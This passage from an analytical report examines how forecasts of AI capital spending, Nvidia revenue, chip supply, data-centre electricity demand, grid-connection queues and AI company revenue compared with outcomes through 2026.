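Analysts' first estimates were usually too low, or at least lower than their later ones, well before the present boom, as the 33% average shows. The whole pattern is therefore less likely to come from a single surprise about AI. However, Barron's studied only companies that grew into hyperscalers, and analysts who followed large companies that stopped growing may have made the opposite error.

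Forecasters still expect capital spending to grow more slowly in 2027. In August, the four-company consensus was $935 billion, 28% above guidance for 2026, which implied growth of 79%. Fitzgerald considers $1 trillion likely. In May, Bank of America expected AI capex of more than $1 trillion in 2027, and it has since given a figure of up to $1,163 billion. TrendForce raised its forecast of 2027 growth from 50% to 60%, which takes its nine-company total above $1.5 trillion.

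The consensus forecast for hyperscaler capex is almost flat after 2027. Vanguard, an asset manager, gives figures of about $1.1 trillion for 2027, $1.2 trillion for 2028, $1.1 trillion for 2029 and $1.2 trillion for 2030. Goldman Sachs expects AI capex to keep rising, from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.64 trillion in 2031. A plateau is possible, since the companies' free cash flow is already shrinking. But the consensus also looked flat in September 2024, when analysts expected spending to be only 12% higher in 2026 than in 2025.

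### When spending fell short

Hyperscalers' capex sometimes falls. In Vanguard's series, it rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $131 billion in 2021 and $159 billion in 2022, then slipped to $154 billion in 2023. Extending the average annual growth rate of the previous two years would have produced a 2023 forecast of about $204 billion, a third too high. Spending then jumped 56% in 2024, so treating the dip as a new trend would have been just as misleading.

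The low forecasts for 2024 are easier to defend than those for 2025 and 2026. Spending had fallen 3% the year before, so an estimate of 20–30% growth already assumed a strong recovery. For the later years, analysts predicted a sharp slowdown immediately after a year of more than 50% growth, and they did so again in August 2025.

Microsoft and Alphabet both had lower capital spending than forecast in the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion, when it had forecast $50 billion and analysts had expected an average of $50.7 billion, according to *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion, when analysts had expected $55.1 billion. Microsoft said that companies that rent it computing capacity had delivered late. It expects some of that capacity in the first half of 2027, so the delay lowers a forecast for 2026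 and raises one for 2027 without changing how much Microsoft wants to build.

Full-year guidance for 2026 may also be too high for some companies and too low for others. To reach it, Alphabet would have to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter and Meta $49–59 billion, far above the $51 billion and $35 billion they spent in the third. Amazon had spent about $179 billion by the end of September, which leaves $41 billion of its planned $220 billion, compared with the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter. If all three repeated their third-quarter spending, Alphabet and Meta would fall short of their guidance and Amazon would exceed its own by almost $40 billion. The four-company total could therefore be about right even if the guidance for most of the companies is wrong.

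### Nvidia's guidance and results

Much of this capex goes to Nvidia, whose guidance is a forecast of how many chips it can deliver in the next three months and at what price. In May 2023, Nvidia forecast revenue of $11.0 billion for its next quarter. According to Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) Q1 2024 earnings results beat EPS & revenue expectations*, analysts had expected $7.2 billion, the same as its revenue in the quarter just ended. Revenue reached $22.1 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2024.

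The table compares guidance with results in five later quarters. The results come from Nvidia's *Revenue by Market Platform* and its November 2026 release. Most of the guidance comes from Nvidia's announcements, but the figure of about $78 billion comes from Blackwood's *Nvidia results for fourth-quarter and Fiscal 2026*, and the $108 billion figure comes from HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026).

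| Quarter ended | Guidance | Result | Excess over guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $28.0 billion | $30.0 billion | 7.3% |
| July 2025 | $45.0 billion | $46.7 billion | 3.9% |
| April 2026 | About $78 billion | $81.6 billion | 4.6% |
| July 2026 | $91.0 billion | $96.2 billion | 5.7% |
| October 2026 | $108 billion | $115.8 billion | 7.3% |

Nvidia's revenue guidance for each of the three July quarters had a margin of 2% either way, and revenue was well above that range each time. The excess is small compared with the errors in yearly capex forecasts, but large relative to the growth being forecast. In the quarter to July 2026, for example, Nvidia's guidance implied growth of about 11.5% over the previous quarter, but revenue grew 18%.

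Repeated results above guidance are consistent with the incentive to publish guidance the company can be confident of beating. Guidance also depends on specific assumptions. Nvidia said its July 2025 guidance allowed for the loss of about $8.0 billion in sales of the H20, a chip affected by new American export controls. Without the controls, the guidance would have been about $53 billion. For July 2026, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, so any such sales would have pushed revenue further above guidance.

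Analysts corrected for only part of the caution in Nvidia's guidance. S&P Global (2026) reports that revenue for the July 2026 quarter was 4.2% above the consensus, which implies a consensus of about $92.3 billion. That consensus was 1.5% above Nvidia's guidance, about a quarter of the amount by which revenue exceeded the guidance. The correction looks small given the earlier results. Analysts were further off for the July 2024 quarter, for which they expected $26.8 billion until Nvidia gave its guidance (Fortune, 2024).

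A total can also exceed expectations while part of it falls short. In July 2026, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers were 11.7% above the consensus, but its sales to other cloud companies, industry and businesses were 4.1% below it. Analysts had underestimated sales to the largest customers and slightly overestimated how quickly AI spending was spreading to the rest.

Estimates of Nvidia's revenue for the "next fiscal year" can overstate revisions because the year they refer to changes. Kindig writes that estimates for fiscal 2027, the year ending in January 2027, rose 123% from the spring of 2025 to $561.5 billion in August 2026. But Nvidia's revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 and its guidance for the fourth add up to only about $424 billion. Kindig's chart follows estimates for the "next fiscal year", which meant fiscal 2027 in 2025 and fiscal 2028 from February 2026. The series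 jumped by about $90 billion in one week that month. Kindig attributes the jump to the hyperscalers' new guidance, but the change of year probably explains much of it.

In spring 2025, analysts estimated that Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 alone would be about $250 billion. Revenue is on course to be about 70% higher, so analysts greatly underestimated it, but by much less than the published 123%.

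In November 2026, Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth in fiscal 2028 from about 70% to 75%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Growth of 75% on fiscal 2027 revenue of $424 billion would give about $742 billion, almost a third more than analysts appear to have expected in August. That $424 billion includes Nvidia's guidance of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, which is 12% more than in the previous quarter. The January quarter has an extra week, which adds about 8%, so the underlying growth is about 4%.

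AMD has made an even larger revision to its growth forecast for server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside AI chips. In November 2025 it expected the market to grow 18% a year. By August 2026 it expected growth of more than 50% a year through 2030, as Kindig reports. After four years, the market would be at least 2.6 times as large at the new rate as at the old rate. AI agents are one possible reason for the revision, since analysts at Evercore think they could increase demand for CPUs.

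### Packaging and memory

After a manufacturer such as TSMC makes the processor for an AI chip, a packaging plant mounts it next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a base with very fine wiring. The short, dense connections let the processor read data fast enough to avoid idling. The plant then attaches the assembly to a substrate, which connects it to the circuit board. Each step needs specialised equipment, and suppliers can't quickly convert ordinary production lines.

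The scarcest input sets the number of finished chips. If there are enough processors for 12 million chips, enough packaging for 10 million and enough memory for 8 million, suppliers can deliver 8 million. A new packaging plant would not raise that number until memory production also grew. Forecasters can therefore sharply raise their estimate of packaging capacity and still have no reason to raise their forecast of finished chips.

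Uncertainty about several inputs also lowers expected chip output. Suppose packaging and memory are each equally likely to allow 8 million or 12 million chips, independently of each other. The average for each is 10 million. But output reaches 12 million only if both inputs allow it, which has a one-in-four chance, so average output is 9 million. A forecaster who models one bottleneck carefully and ignores the others will tend to forecast too many chips.

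Capacity forecasts can also be too low, because buyers pay suppliers to expand. Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, based on the packaging capacity allotted to them, was probably too low. Fitzgerald has observed that over the last decade or so markets got around supply shortages better than anyone had predicted.

Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Tom's Hardware reports that the latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory contracts. Nvidia also announced new packaging and substrate suppliers, and said it might pay some suppliers in advance so that they could expand faster. Nvidia said it raised the fiscal 2028 forecast because of additional manufacturing capacity and stronger demand.

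Commitments provide a rough check on a forecast of output. Of the $390 billion, $203 billion falls due in fiscal 2028. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72–73% that year, so revenue of $742 billion would mean direct costs of about $204 billion. The company has ordered about as much as it needs to meet its revenue forecast, although some of those orders may be for products it will sell later.

Orders don't guarantee delivery. The memory shortage has also already raised capex forecasts by making memory more expensive. Kindig gives worldwide memory sales of $89.9 billion in 2023, a depressed year, and forecasts of $889 billion for 2026 and $1.28 trillion for 2027. These totals include memory for phones and ordinary computers, and they reflect higher volumes as well as higher prices. Nvidia has so far absorbed some of the extra cost to honour orders at agreed prices, and expects its gross margin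 to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% as a result. It plans to revise its prices in fiscal 2028. If it raises them, hyperscalers' capex forecasts may go up again even if the companies buy no more chips than planned.

### A forecast of the world's AI chips

In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, Romeo Dean expected the world's total AI-relevant compute to grow 2.25× a year, from about 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to about 100 million in December 2027. Epoch AI has since estimated that this total, also measured in H100 equivalents, about tripled in 2025, so Dean's growth forecast seems to have been too cautious.

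At 2.25× a year, Dean's 10 million H100e in March would have grown to about 18 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by then, of which 12–16 million were running. Dean forecast the compute available to users, which is closer to the number running. His figure was therefore probably too high, because his high starting point more than offset the low growth rate.

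The two rates also cover different periods. Dean's is an average over almost three years, so it allows for a fast start followed by a slowdown. If yearly sales continue to grow 2.5-fold, the rate Epoch AI has found since 2024, cumulative sales will reach about 137 million H100e by the end of 2027. About 108 million of these would be running if chips start operating one quarter after delivery, and about 86 million if they take two quarters. Dean's forecast of 100 million falls between these figures, even though the stock grew considerably faster in 2025 than he expected.

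## Forecasts of electricity demand and data-centre construction

Forecasts about computing have erred in both directions. Financial analysts repeatedly underestimated how much companies would spend on AI, but some of the best-known forecasts of computers' electricity use have been far too high.

### From coal to efficiency

In May 1999 the consultants Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in Forbes that computers were sharply increasing demand for electricity. They claimed that creating, storing and moving 2 megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article. *The Computer and the Dynamo*, in American Scientist, quotes their main calculation, which estimated that at least 100 million devices on the Internet used 290 TWh a year, about 8% of US demand. Including manufacturing and computers outside the network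 raised their estimate to about 13%, and Huber and Mills thought it reasonable to project that half of the grid would come to serve the digital economy.

The weak point in Mills's estimate was the electricity use it assumed for each device. Dividing 290 TWh by 100 million devices gives 2,900 kilowatt-hours each a year, or about 330 watts day and night. Koomey and colleagues (1999) used measured data and more accurate assumptions in *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'*, which cut Mills's total by about a factor of eight. That would lower it from 8% of US electricity demand to about 1%.

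Koomey's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had made its own forecast in 1995 of how much electricity offices would use in 2000. Actual use was within 15% of the forecast, according to *Energy End-Use Forecasting*. The forecast was slightly too low, which the group attributed to the number of people who left computers and printers on overnight.

Later accounts disagree about when Huber and Mills expected their prediction to come true. RMI, an energy research organisation, says they predicted 50% of US electricity by 2008, while IEEE Spectrum reported 30–50% within 20 years. In 2009 Marlo Lewis was still asking, in *Mark Mills*, whether Mills had been a prophet. Both versions were far too high. Even in late 2024, data centres used about 1% of the world's electricity, half as much as household devices such as computers, phones and televisions, according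 to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *What the data centre and AI boom could mean*.

Another set of high estimates came from researchers who assumed that energy use would follow the growth in demand for data. Some concluded that data centres' consumption had doubled since 2010 (AGCI, *March 2020 Research Review*, 2020). Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, instead based their estimate on the equipment in use. They found that consumption rose only 6% between 2010 and 2018, to 205 TWh, while computing grew by 550% (Axios, *Study*, 2020). Servers had become more efficient, operators ran more tasks on each one, and work had moved from small facilities to very large ones.

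These figures imply that computing and its energy efficiency each grew by roughly 26% a year, so energy use barely changed. Data Center Dynamics reported that Masanet and colleagues thought further efficiency improvements could allow computing to double again with a negligible increase in energy use. At the earlier growth rate, that doubling would have taken about three years.

Forecasts that extended the flat trend much further were too low, the opposite of Huber and Mills's mistake. By 2024 data centres used about 415 TWh, twice the 2018 level. AI chips kept improving, and the IEA found that their efficiency had doubled every two and a half to three years, or 26–32% a year, about the same rate as the overall efficiency gain before 2018. But AI computing capacity was growing several times faster than that.

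### The IEA's estimates

In January 2024 the IEA forecast that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies would together use 620–1,050 TWh in 2026, with a base case of just over 800 TWh (text reproduced in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024*, 2024). Cryptocurrencies accounted for about 110 TWh of the 2022 total and 160 TWh of the 2026 base case. The later estimates in the table, from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* and *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, cover data centres only.

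| Edition | Estimate of recent use | Base forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as published | 460 TWh in 2022 | Just over 800 TWh in 2026 |
| January 2024, without cryptocurrencies | About 350 TWh in 2022 | About 640 TWh in 2026 |
| April 2025 | 415 TWh in 2024 | 945 TWh in 2030 |
| 2026 update | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 |

If consumption grows steadily from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, it will be about 555 TWh in 2026. That is almost a third below the 800 TWh in the January 2024 forecast, but only about 13% below it once cryptocurrencies are excluded. The 2024 estimate and the 12% annual growth that the IEA reports imply consumption of about 330 TWh in 2022. This is lower than the forecast's starting point, which explains roughly two fifths of the 13% reduction, and slower growth than the IEA expected explains the rest.

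The IEA changed its central projection of data centres' electricity consumption in 2030 by only 5 TWh, or 0.5%. Over roughly the same period, forecasts of the largest technology companies' 2026 capital spending rose by more than half. The IEA found that data centres' consumption had grown 17% in 2025, in line with its projections. Investment was booming and developers were proposing many more projects, but the IEA kept its 2030 projection almost unchanged because shortages of chips, electrical equipment and grid connections made faster growth less likely.

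The regional figures changed much more. The approximate levels below are derived from the expected increase for each region, which the 2025 edition gives in terawatt-hours and as a percentage.

| Region | January 2024: use in 2022 | January 2024: forecast for 2026 | April 2025: use in 2024 | April 2025: forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 200 TWh | Almost 260 TWh | About 185 TWh | About 425 TWh |
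| China | | About 300 TWh | About 105 TWh | About 280 TWh |
| EU (2024 edition) or Europe (2025 edition) | Just under 100 TWh | Almost 150 TWh | About 65 TWh | About 110 TWh |

The IEA raised its forecast of growth in US data-centre electricity use from about 7% to 15% a year. But it also lowered its estimate of past use, so that its new figure for 2024 was below its earlier figure for 2022. Steady growth from the new starting point gives about 245 TWh in 2026, slightly below the old forecast. Comparing only the two figures for 2026 would therefore hide the large increase in expected growth.

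The Chinese forecast fell even further. In early 2025 the IEA estimated in *Strong growth in electricity demand is heralding a new Age of Electricity* that China's data centres had used just over 100 TWh in 2024 and could double their use by 2027, which would still be well short of the 300 TWh once expected for 2026. The January 2024 edition cited a Chinese institute's forecast that demand would double between 2020 and 2030 to 400 TWh. That implies 200 TWh in 2020, nearly twice the IEA's later estimate for 2024. The two bodies may have counted different facilities, but poor historical data are clearly part of the problem. In its *Electricity Mid-Year Update* (2024) the IEA had already warned that a lack of reliable data was hampering historical estimates in many regions.

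The January 2024 edition's 2026 forecasts for the United States, China and the EU add up to about 710 TWh, more than the 640 TWh left in its global forecast after subtracting cryptocurrencies. Either some regional figures include cryptocurrencies or the forecasts were inconsistent.

The IEA may have underestimated AI's electricity demand while overestimating the total. In January 2024 it calculated that the AI servers Nvidia had shipped in 2023 would use 7.3 TWh a year, and it expected the AI industry's demand to grow at least tenfold by 2026, which implies at least about 73 TWh a year. Epoch AI now estimates that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. A constant draw of 20 GW would use about 175 TWh a year.

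The latest IEA projection is also hard to reconcile with fast growth in computing capacity. It has electricity use by AI-focused data centres tripling between 2025 and 2030. Epoch AI finds that since mid-2024 the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months, while computing capacity has doubled every seven. Computing per watt at the largest sites has therefore grown about 1.4× a year. At that rate, tripling the electricity would allow about 18 times as much computing in 2030 as in 2025. If computing capacity instead grew 2.5× a year, the rate Epoch AI found for new additions, it would be about 98 times as large by 2030, which would fit the IEA projection only if computing per watt doubled every year.

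The IEA's range is wide enough to cover some of this disagreement. For 2035, its 2025 edition gives about 700 TWh if AI adoption disappoints and bottlenecks persist, and more than 1,700 TWh if adoption accelerates. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2024* reports that the agency describes its *World Energy Outlook* scenarios as aids to decisions and says that none should be viewed as a forecast.

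### Utilities' forecasts for the United States

American utilities have sharply raised their forecasts of electricity demand. The consultancy Grid Strategies adds up the five-year growth in summer peak demand that they forecast in their reports to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Its *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) shows the total rising from 24 GW in 2022 to 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. John Wilson, one of the report's main authors, told Latitude Media that even the 2023 figure had seemed "huge" to him at the time.

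The rise from 64 to 166 GW exaggerates the latest revision because the 2025 total includes updates that planners issued after filing their forecasts. Utility Dive reports that Grid Strategies also found 61 GW of such updates in 2024 and added them to an initial count of 67 GW. The comparable increase is therefore from 128 to 166 GW, or 30%. Each edition also covers a different five-year period, so some of that 30% may be growth that forecasters already expected after the earlier period ended.

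Grid Strategies thinks utilities' forecast of data-centre demand is about 25 GW too high. Utilities expect about 90 GW of new data-centre demand by 2030, while market analysts expect about 65 GW, according to Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’*. Wilson still expects total demand growth of about 140 GW, although some of it may come in the early 2030s.

He also objects to the assumed load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. Utilities assume 96% for new loads, but even an AI data centre has to shut down equipment for maintenance. At 96%, 90 GW of data centres would use about 757 TWh a year, whereas the IEA expects data centres worldwide to add only 465 TWh between 2025 and 2030. For the United States, it forecasts an increase of about 240 TWh from 2024 to 2030, which 65 GW of new data centres could reach at a load factor of only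 42%.

Some of this gap comes from the difference between the size of the connection a developer requests and the power its servers draw. The IEA notes that data centres often start with larger connections than they need and add servers over time. A utility that treats the full connection as demand will therefore overestimate consumption for years, even if the developer completes the project on schedule.

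The cost of such errors can last for decades. The Washington Public Power System, a group of utilities in the Pacific Northwest, planned five nuclear plants, but the demand they were meant to meet never appeared after the energy shocks of the mid-1970s. The group finished only one, and some customers still pay for the others, according to *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

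### Requests to join the grid

In July 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, was tracking requests from large users for about 474 GW. Data centres accounted for roughly 90% of this, ERCOT's chief executive reported in *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026). The grid's record demand is a little over 90 GW.

ERCOT's queue of large-load requests had grown from about 226 GW in December 2025 (Wang, 2025, *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*) to 410 GW in late March (ERCOT, 2026). The queue is a poor forecast of demand because it counts requests. A company only had to fill out an information form to join (Texas Tribune, 2026). By the time the total reached 438 GW, more than 300 GW had no completed study, and some projects had no confirmed connection point (New Project Media, *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*). ERCOT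 said that some of these projects could be speculative, but that others might be waiting for transmission companies to process them.

Duplicate applications inflate the total further. If a developer wants one 500 MW site and applies to four utilities, the combined queues grow by 2 GW, although demand will rise by at most 0.5 GW. Longer queues give other developers a reason to apply in several places too, so the total can rise even if nobody plans another data centre. Industry experts told Latitude Media that they suspect large technology companies of submitting duplicate applications.

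Friedman explains in *Buy the Rumor; Sell the News* that a 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires large users to pay a $100,000 screening fee and disclose duplicate applications within the state. Developers don't have to disclose applications in Virginia, so they can still appear in both states' queues without Texas being told. The fee is small for a project that may cost billions. ERCOT's first group study, Batch Zero, requires financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500 MW site.

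In September 2026 ERCOT sorted the projects for that study, with results given in National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*:

| Classification | Projects | Requested power |
|---|---|---|
| Base load, the top tier | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Studied load, the second tier | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

The top tier holds about 13% of the power sorted, and even those places were conditional. The table shows how advanced the projects are but doesn't directly estimate how many developers will build, because the excluded projects may still enter later studies. AEP, a utility that serves parts of Texas and Virginia, uses a similar filter, basing its forecast on firm customer commitments. According to S&P Global (2025), it had commitments for 24 GW by 2030, also about 13% of the 190 GW in its queue.

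On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to join the Texas grid. ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped approving new connections for data centres of 75 MW or more. It then sent 461 projects a survey of more than 250 questions about their finances, ownership, water use and power supply (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*, 2026). *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that officials said the pause could affect ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast. The findings are due on 10 December, and as of 28 November ERCOT had not publicly indicated that the pause was over. If the next forecast falls, analysts will need to separate projects that were never likely to be built from real ones that the audit delayed.

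### Announced and completed data centres

Even an approved connection may not be fully used. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an anonymous compilation of ERCOT's presentations, gives 9.0 GW of large loads approved to start operating by March 2026 but only 3.9 GW observed in operation. Those figures include users other than data centres, and some of the unused capacity probably belongs to sites that are still installing servers.

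Physical evidence of construction predicts what will open soon better than announcements do. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to follow 86 sites, which it estimates hold 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The largest go from empty land to operation in less than two years, so a site due to open next year should already be visible in satellite images, but the images show little about a project due in 2030. They also cannot provide a cancellation rate by themselves, because they miss projects that developers abandon before clearing the land.

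The IEA compared plans with satellite images for American data centres that intend to generate their own power from natural gas. About one-fifth have started clearing land or building. The rest may start later, but a forecaster who counted every plan as near-term capacity would be far too optimistic.

Evidence on delays across the industry is thin. The Machine Herald (2026), which publishes machine-written articles, attributes to the research firm Sightline Climate an estimate that 30–50% of US data centres due in 2026 will be late or cancelled because of shortages of transformers and other electrical equipment. Even if accurate, the estimate is hard to use because it combines late and cancelled projects. Suppose developers plan to open 10 GW in 2026 and 4 GW of it does not open that year. Forecasts for the end of 2027 need no change if all 4 GW opens a year late, but if developers cancel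 it, forecasts for that date and all later dates fall by 4 GW.

In its 2026 update, the IEA treats the current bottlenecks mainly as delays. Investment now going into chip factories and electrical equipment could relieve them and push demand above the agency's earlier high case after 2030.

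## Forecasts of revenue, users and business adoption

Companies can keep building data centres only if customers eventually pay for the AI that runs in them. Even forecasters who expected rapid progress have greatly underestimated how much customers would pay. There is less evidence on the accuracy of forecasts of how widely people and firms would use AI, but some were too high.

### The AI Digest survey

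Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast how AI would develop in 2025. Of the 421 people who took part, 317 forecast the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year. Their median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to an analysis by Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

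Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and most of their median forecasts for five technical benchmarks were close to the results.

The survey form gave the current run rate as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. The true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast therefore implied growth of 3.4× from the figure the forecasters saw, while actual growth from the correct starting point was 4.75×:

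30.4 ÷ 16 = (6.4 ÷ 4.7) × (4.75 ÷ 3.40) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40 ≈ 1.9

On a logarithmic scale, almost half of the error came from old data about the present. The rest came from underestimating growth.

The growth forecast was reasonable given past data. You and Bye estimate that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1× in 2024, so the median forecaster, whose forecast implied 3.4× growth, already expected a slight acceleration. OpenAI grew about 3.6× in 2025, from $5.5 billion to around $20 billion, close to the implied forecast. Anthropic grew tenfold, from $0.9 billion to $9 billion. If both had grown 3.4×, the total would have been about $22 billion. Anthropic's faster growth accounts for about two thirds of the gap between that figure and the actual total.

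When companies grow at different rates, the growth rate of their combined revenue rises even if each company's own rate stays constant. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had been growing 3.4× a year and Anthropic 10× since each reached $1 billion in annualized revenue. From starting points of $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic, those rates produce combined growth of 4.3× in the first year and 5.5× in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Extrapolating the total from its past growth rate will therefore give forecasts that are too low for as long as the company that started smaller keeps growing faster.

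Some forecasters may have thought the question was about total revenue for the year, which would be much lower than the December run rate. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much. Of the 33 forecasters who explained their answers, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full-year total. And anyone who just multiplied the figure on the form by a growth factor would have given the same answer under either reading.

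The forecasters were also too confident. On the revenue question, 111 of them gave a valid range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, but only 57.7% of the ranges contained it. For the survey's other six numerical questions, the share was between 70% and 87%. But all 111 ranges were for the same number, so they show only that forecasters misjudged one year.

### Cotra's review and AI 2027

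Ajeya Cotra finished third in the survey, yet she forecast a combined run rate of only $17 billion. In a review of her predictions on Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she had misread the question as asking for the year's total revenue. Her forecast was almost exactly right for total revenue. OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and Anthropic's was $4.59 billion, as Mint reports from Anthropic's filing. The two total $17.7 billion, without xAI.

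Cotra doesn't count this as a success, because she got her answer by multiplying the survey's starting figure, which was a run rate. She started from about $4.5 billion, so she had assumed growth of 3.8×. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of about $24 billion, and the outcome would have been only 26% above it.

AI 2027, published in April 2025, was much closer. Its scenario had the leading AI company reaching a revenue run rate of $18 billion by the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts OpenAI's at about $20 billion.

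| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Date made | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median, three companies | Around the end of 2024 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 |
| Cotra, three companies | December 2024 | $17 billion | $30.5 billion | 1.8 |
| AI 2027, leading company | April 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | 1.1 |

AI 2027 drew on several more months of data than the survey's forecasters had. It also covered only the leading company, so Anthropic's exceptional growth could not affect the result. Its forecast of OpenAI's valuation was less accurate. It predicted that the valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025, but it was at that level in October.

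AI 2027 forecast that the leading company would reach a revenue run rate of $55 billion in 2026. Anthropic's was already $81 billion on 31 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), so the forecast was much too low. But someone who kept comparing it with OpenAI's run rate, which was just over $40 billion in August, could still conclude that the forecast was too high.

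Cotra's median forecast for the three companies' combined run rate in December 2026 is $110 billion. She describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the 2025 outcome, and a fivefold increase would give about $150 billion. Anthropic's October figure and OpenAI's August figure already total more than $120 billion. Her median therefore looks too low again, although she gave a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion.

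### What the companies expected to earn

AI developers, who see their own sales every day, forecast revenue a few weeks or months ahead better than outsiders do, although results have still been above their projections.

| Company and period | Date of projection | Projected revenue | Actual revenue | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Not given | $10 billion | $13.07 billion | 31% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | December 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.59 billion | 2% |
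| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | After the first quarter | $10.9 billion | $11.56 billion | 6% |

Anthropic's December projection came from a set that Epoch AI calls "optimistic", but the actual result was slightly higher. The projection for the second quarter of 2026 comes from press reports collected in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic also expected an operating profit of $559 million that quarter and made $974 million, so it underestimated profit by much more than revenue. When costs and revenue are both large, a small error in either can cause a large error in profit.

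Longer-range projections have fallen further behind actual revenue. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had "optimistically" projected combined revenue of $85 billion for 2027. In August 2026 their combined run rate was already $105 billion, so revenue would have to fall by about a fifth from that rate for the projection to be right. OpenAI has also raised its revenue projection for 2030, though it is unclear by how much.

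Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both expected to grow more slowly that year than their recent trends implied, according to reporting by The Information that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI also considered its own extrapolation aggressive, since growth this fast often slows as companies get larger. Anthropic's growth had already slowed to 7× a year since July 2025. The extrapolation showed Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in mid-2026, but it had apparently done so by about the end of the first quarter. Peers, in *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, calculated that Anthropic had a run rate of $30 billion, against $24 billion for OpenAI ($2 billion a month).

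That comparison depends on how the companies count sales made through cloud platforms. Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives from the platform. If a quarter of Anthropic's $30 billion came from such sales and its share of them was one fifth, OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's run rate to $24 billion and eliminate its lead.

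Run rates are also easy to confuse with annual revenue. Tech Brew gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as roughly $10 billion, more than twice the $4.59 billion in the company's filing but close to its run rate at the end of that year. A mistake like this can be as large as the survey's forecast error. The run rates are unaudited, and outsiders usually learn them from company announcements or leaks to reporters.

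### Anthropic's tenfold plan

Clubic (2026) reported in *'It surprised us'* that at the start of 2026 Anthropic had planned enough computing capacity for tenfold growth a year. Demand then grew much faster. Parekh quotes a New York Times report in *AI* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company could grow by 80 times that year.

The 80× figure annualises growth from a single quarter. Epoch AI explains that revenue tripling every quarter would grow about 80-fold in a year, which it considered almost certainly impossible. The result also depends on the measure of revenue. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, or about 120× a year. Its quarterly revenue rose from about $2.0 billion to $4.73 billion, or only about 30× a year. Quarterly revenue responds more slowly because it includes the weeks before most of the increase.

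Anthropic responded by renting computing capacity from xAI, a competitor. The deal covers all of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. It costs up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025.

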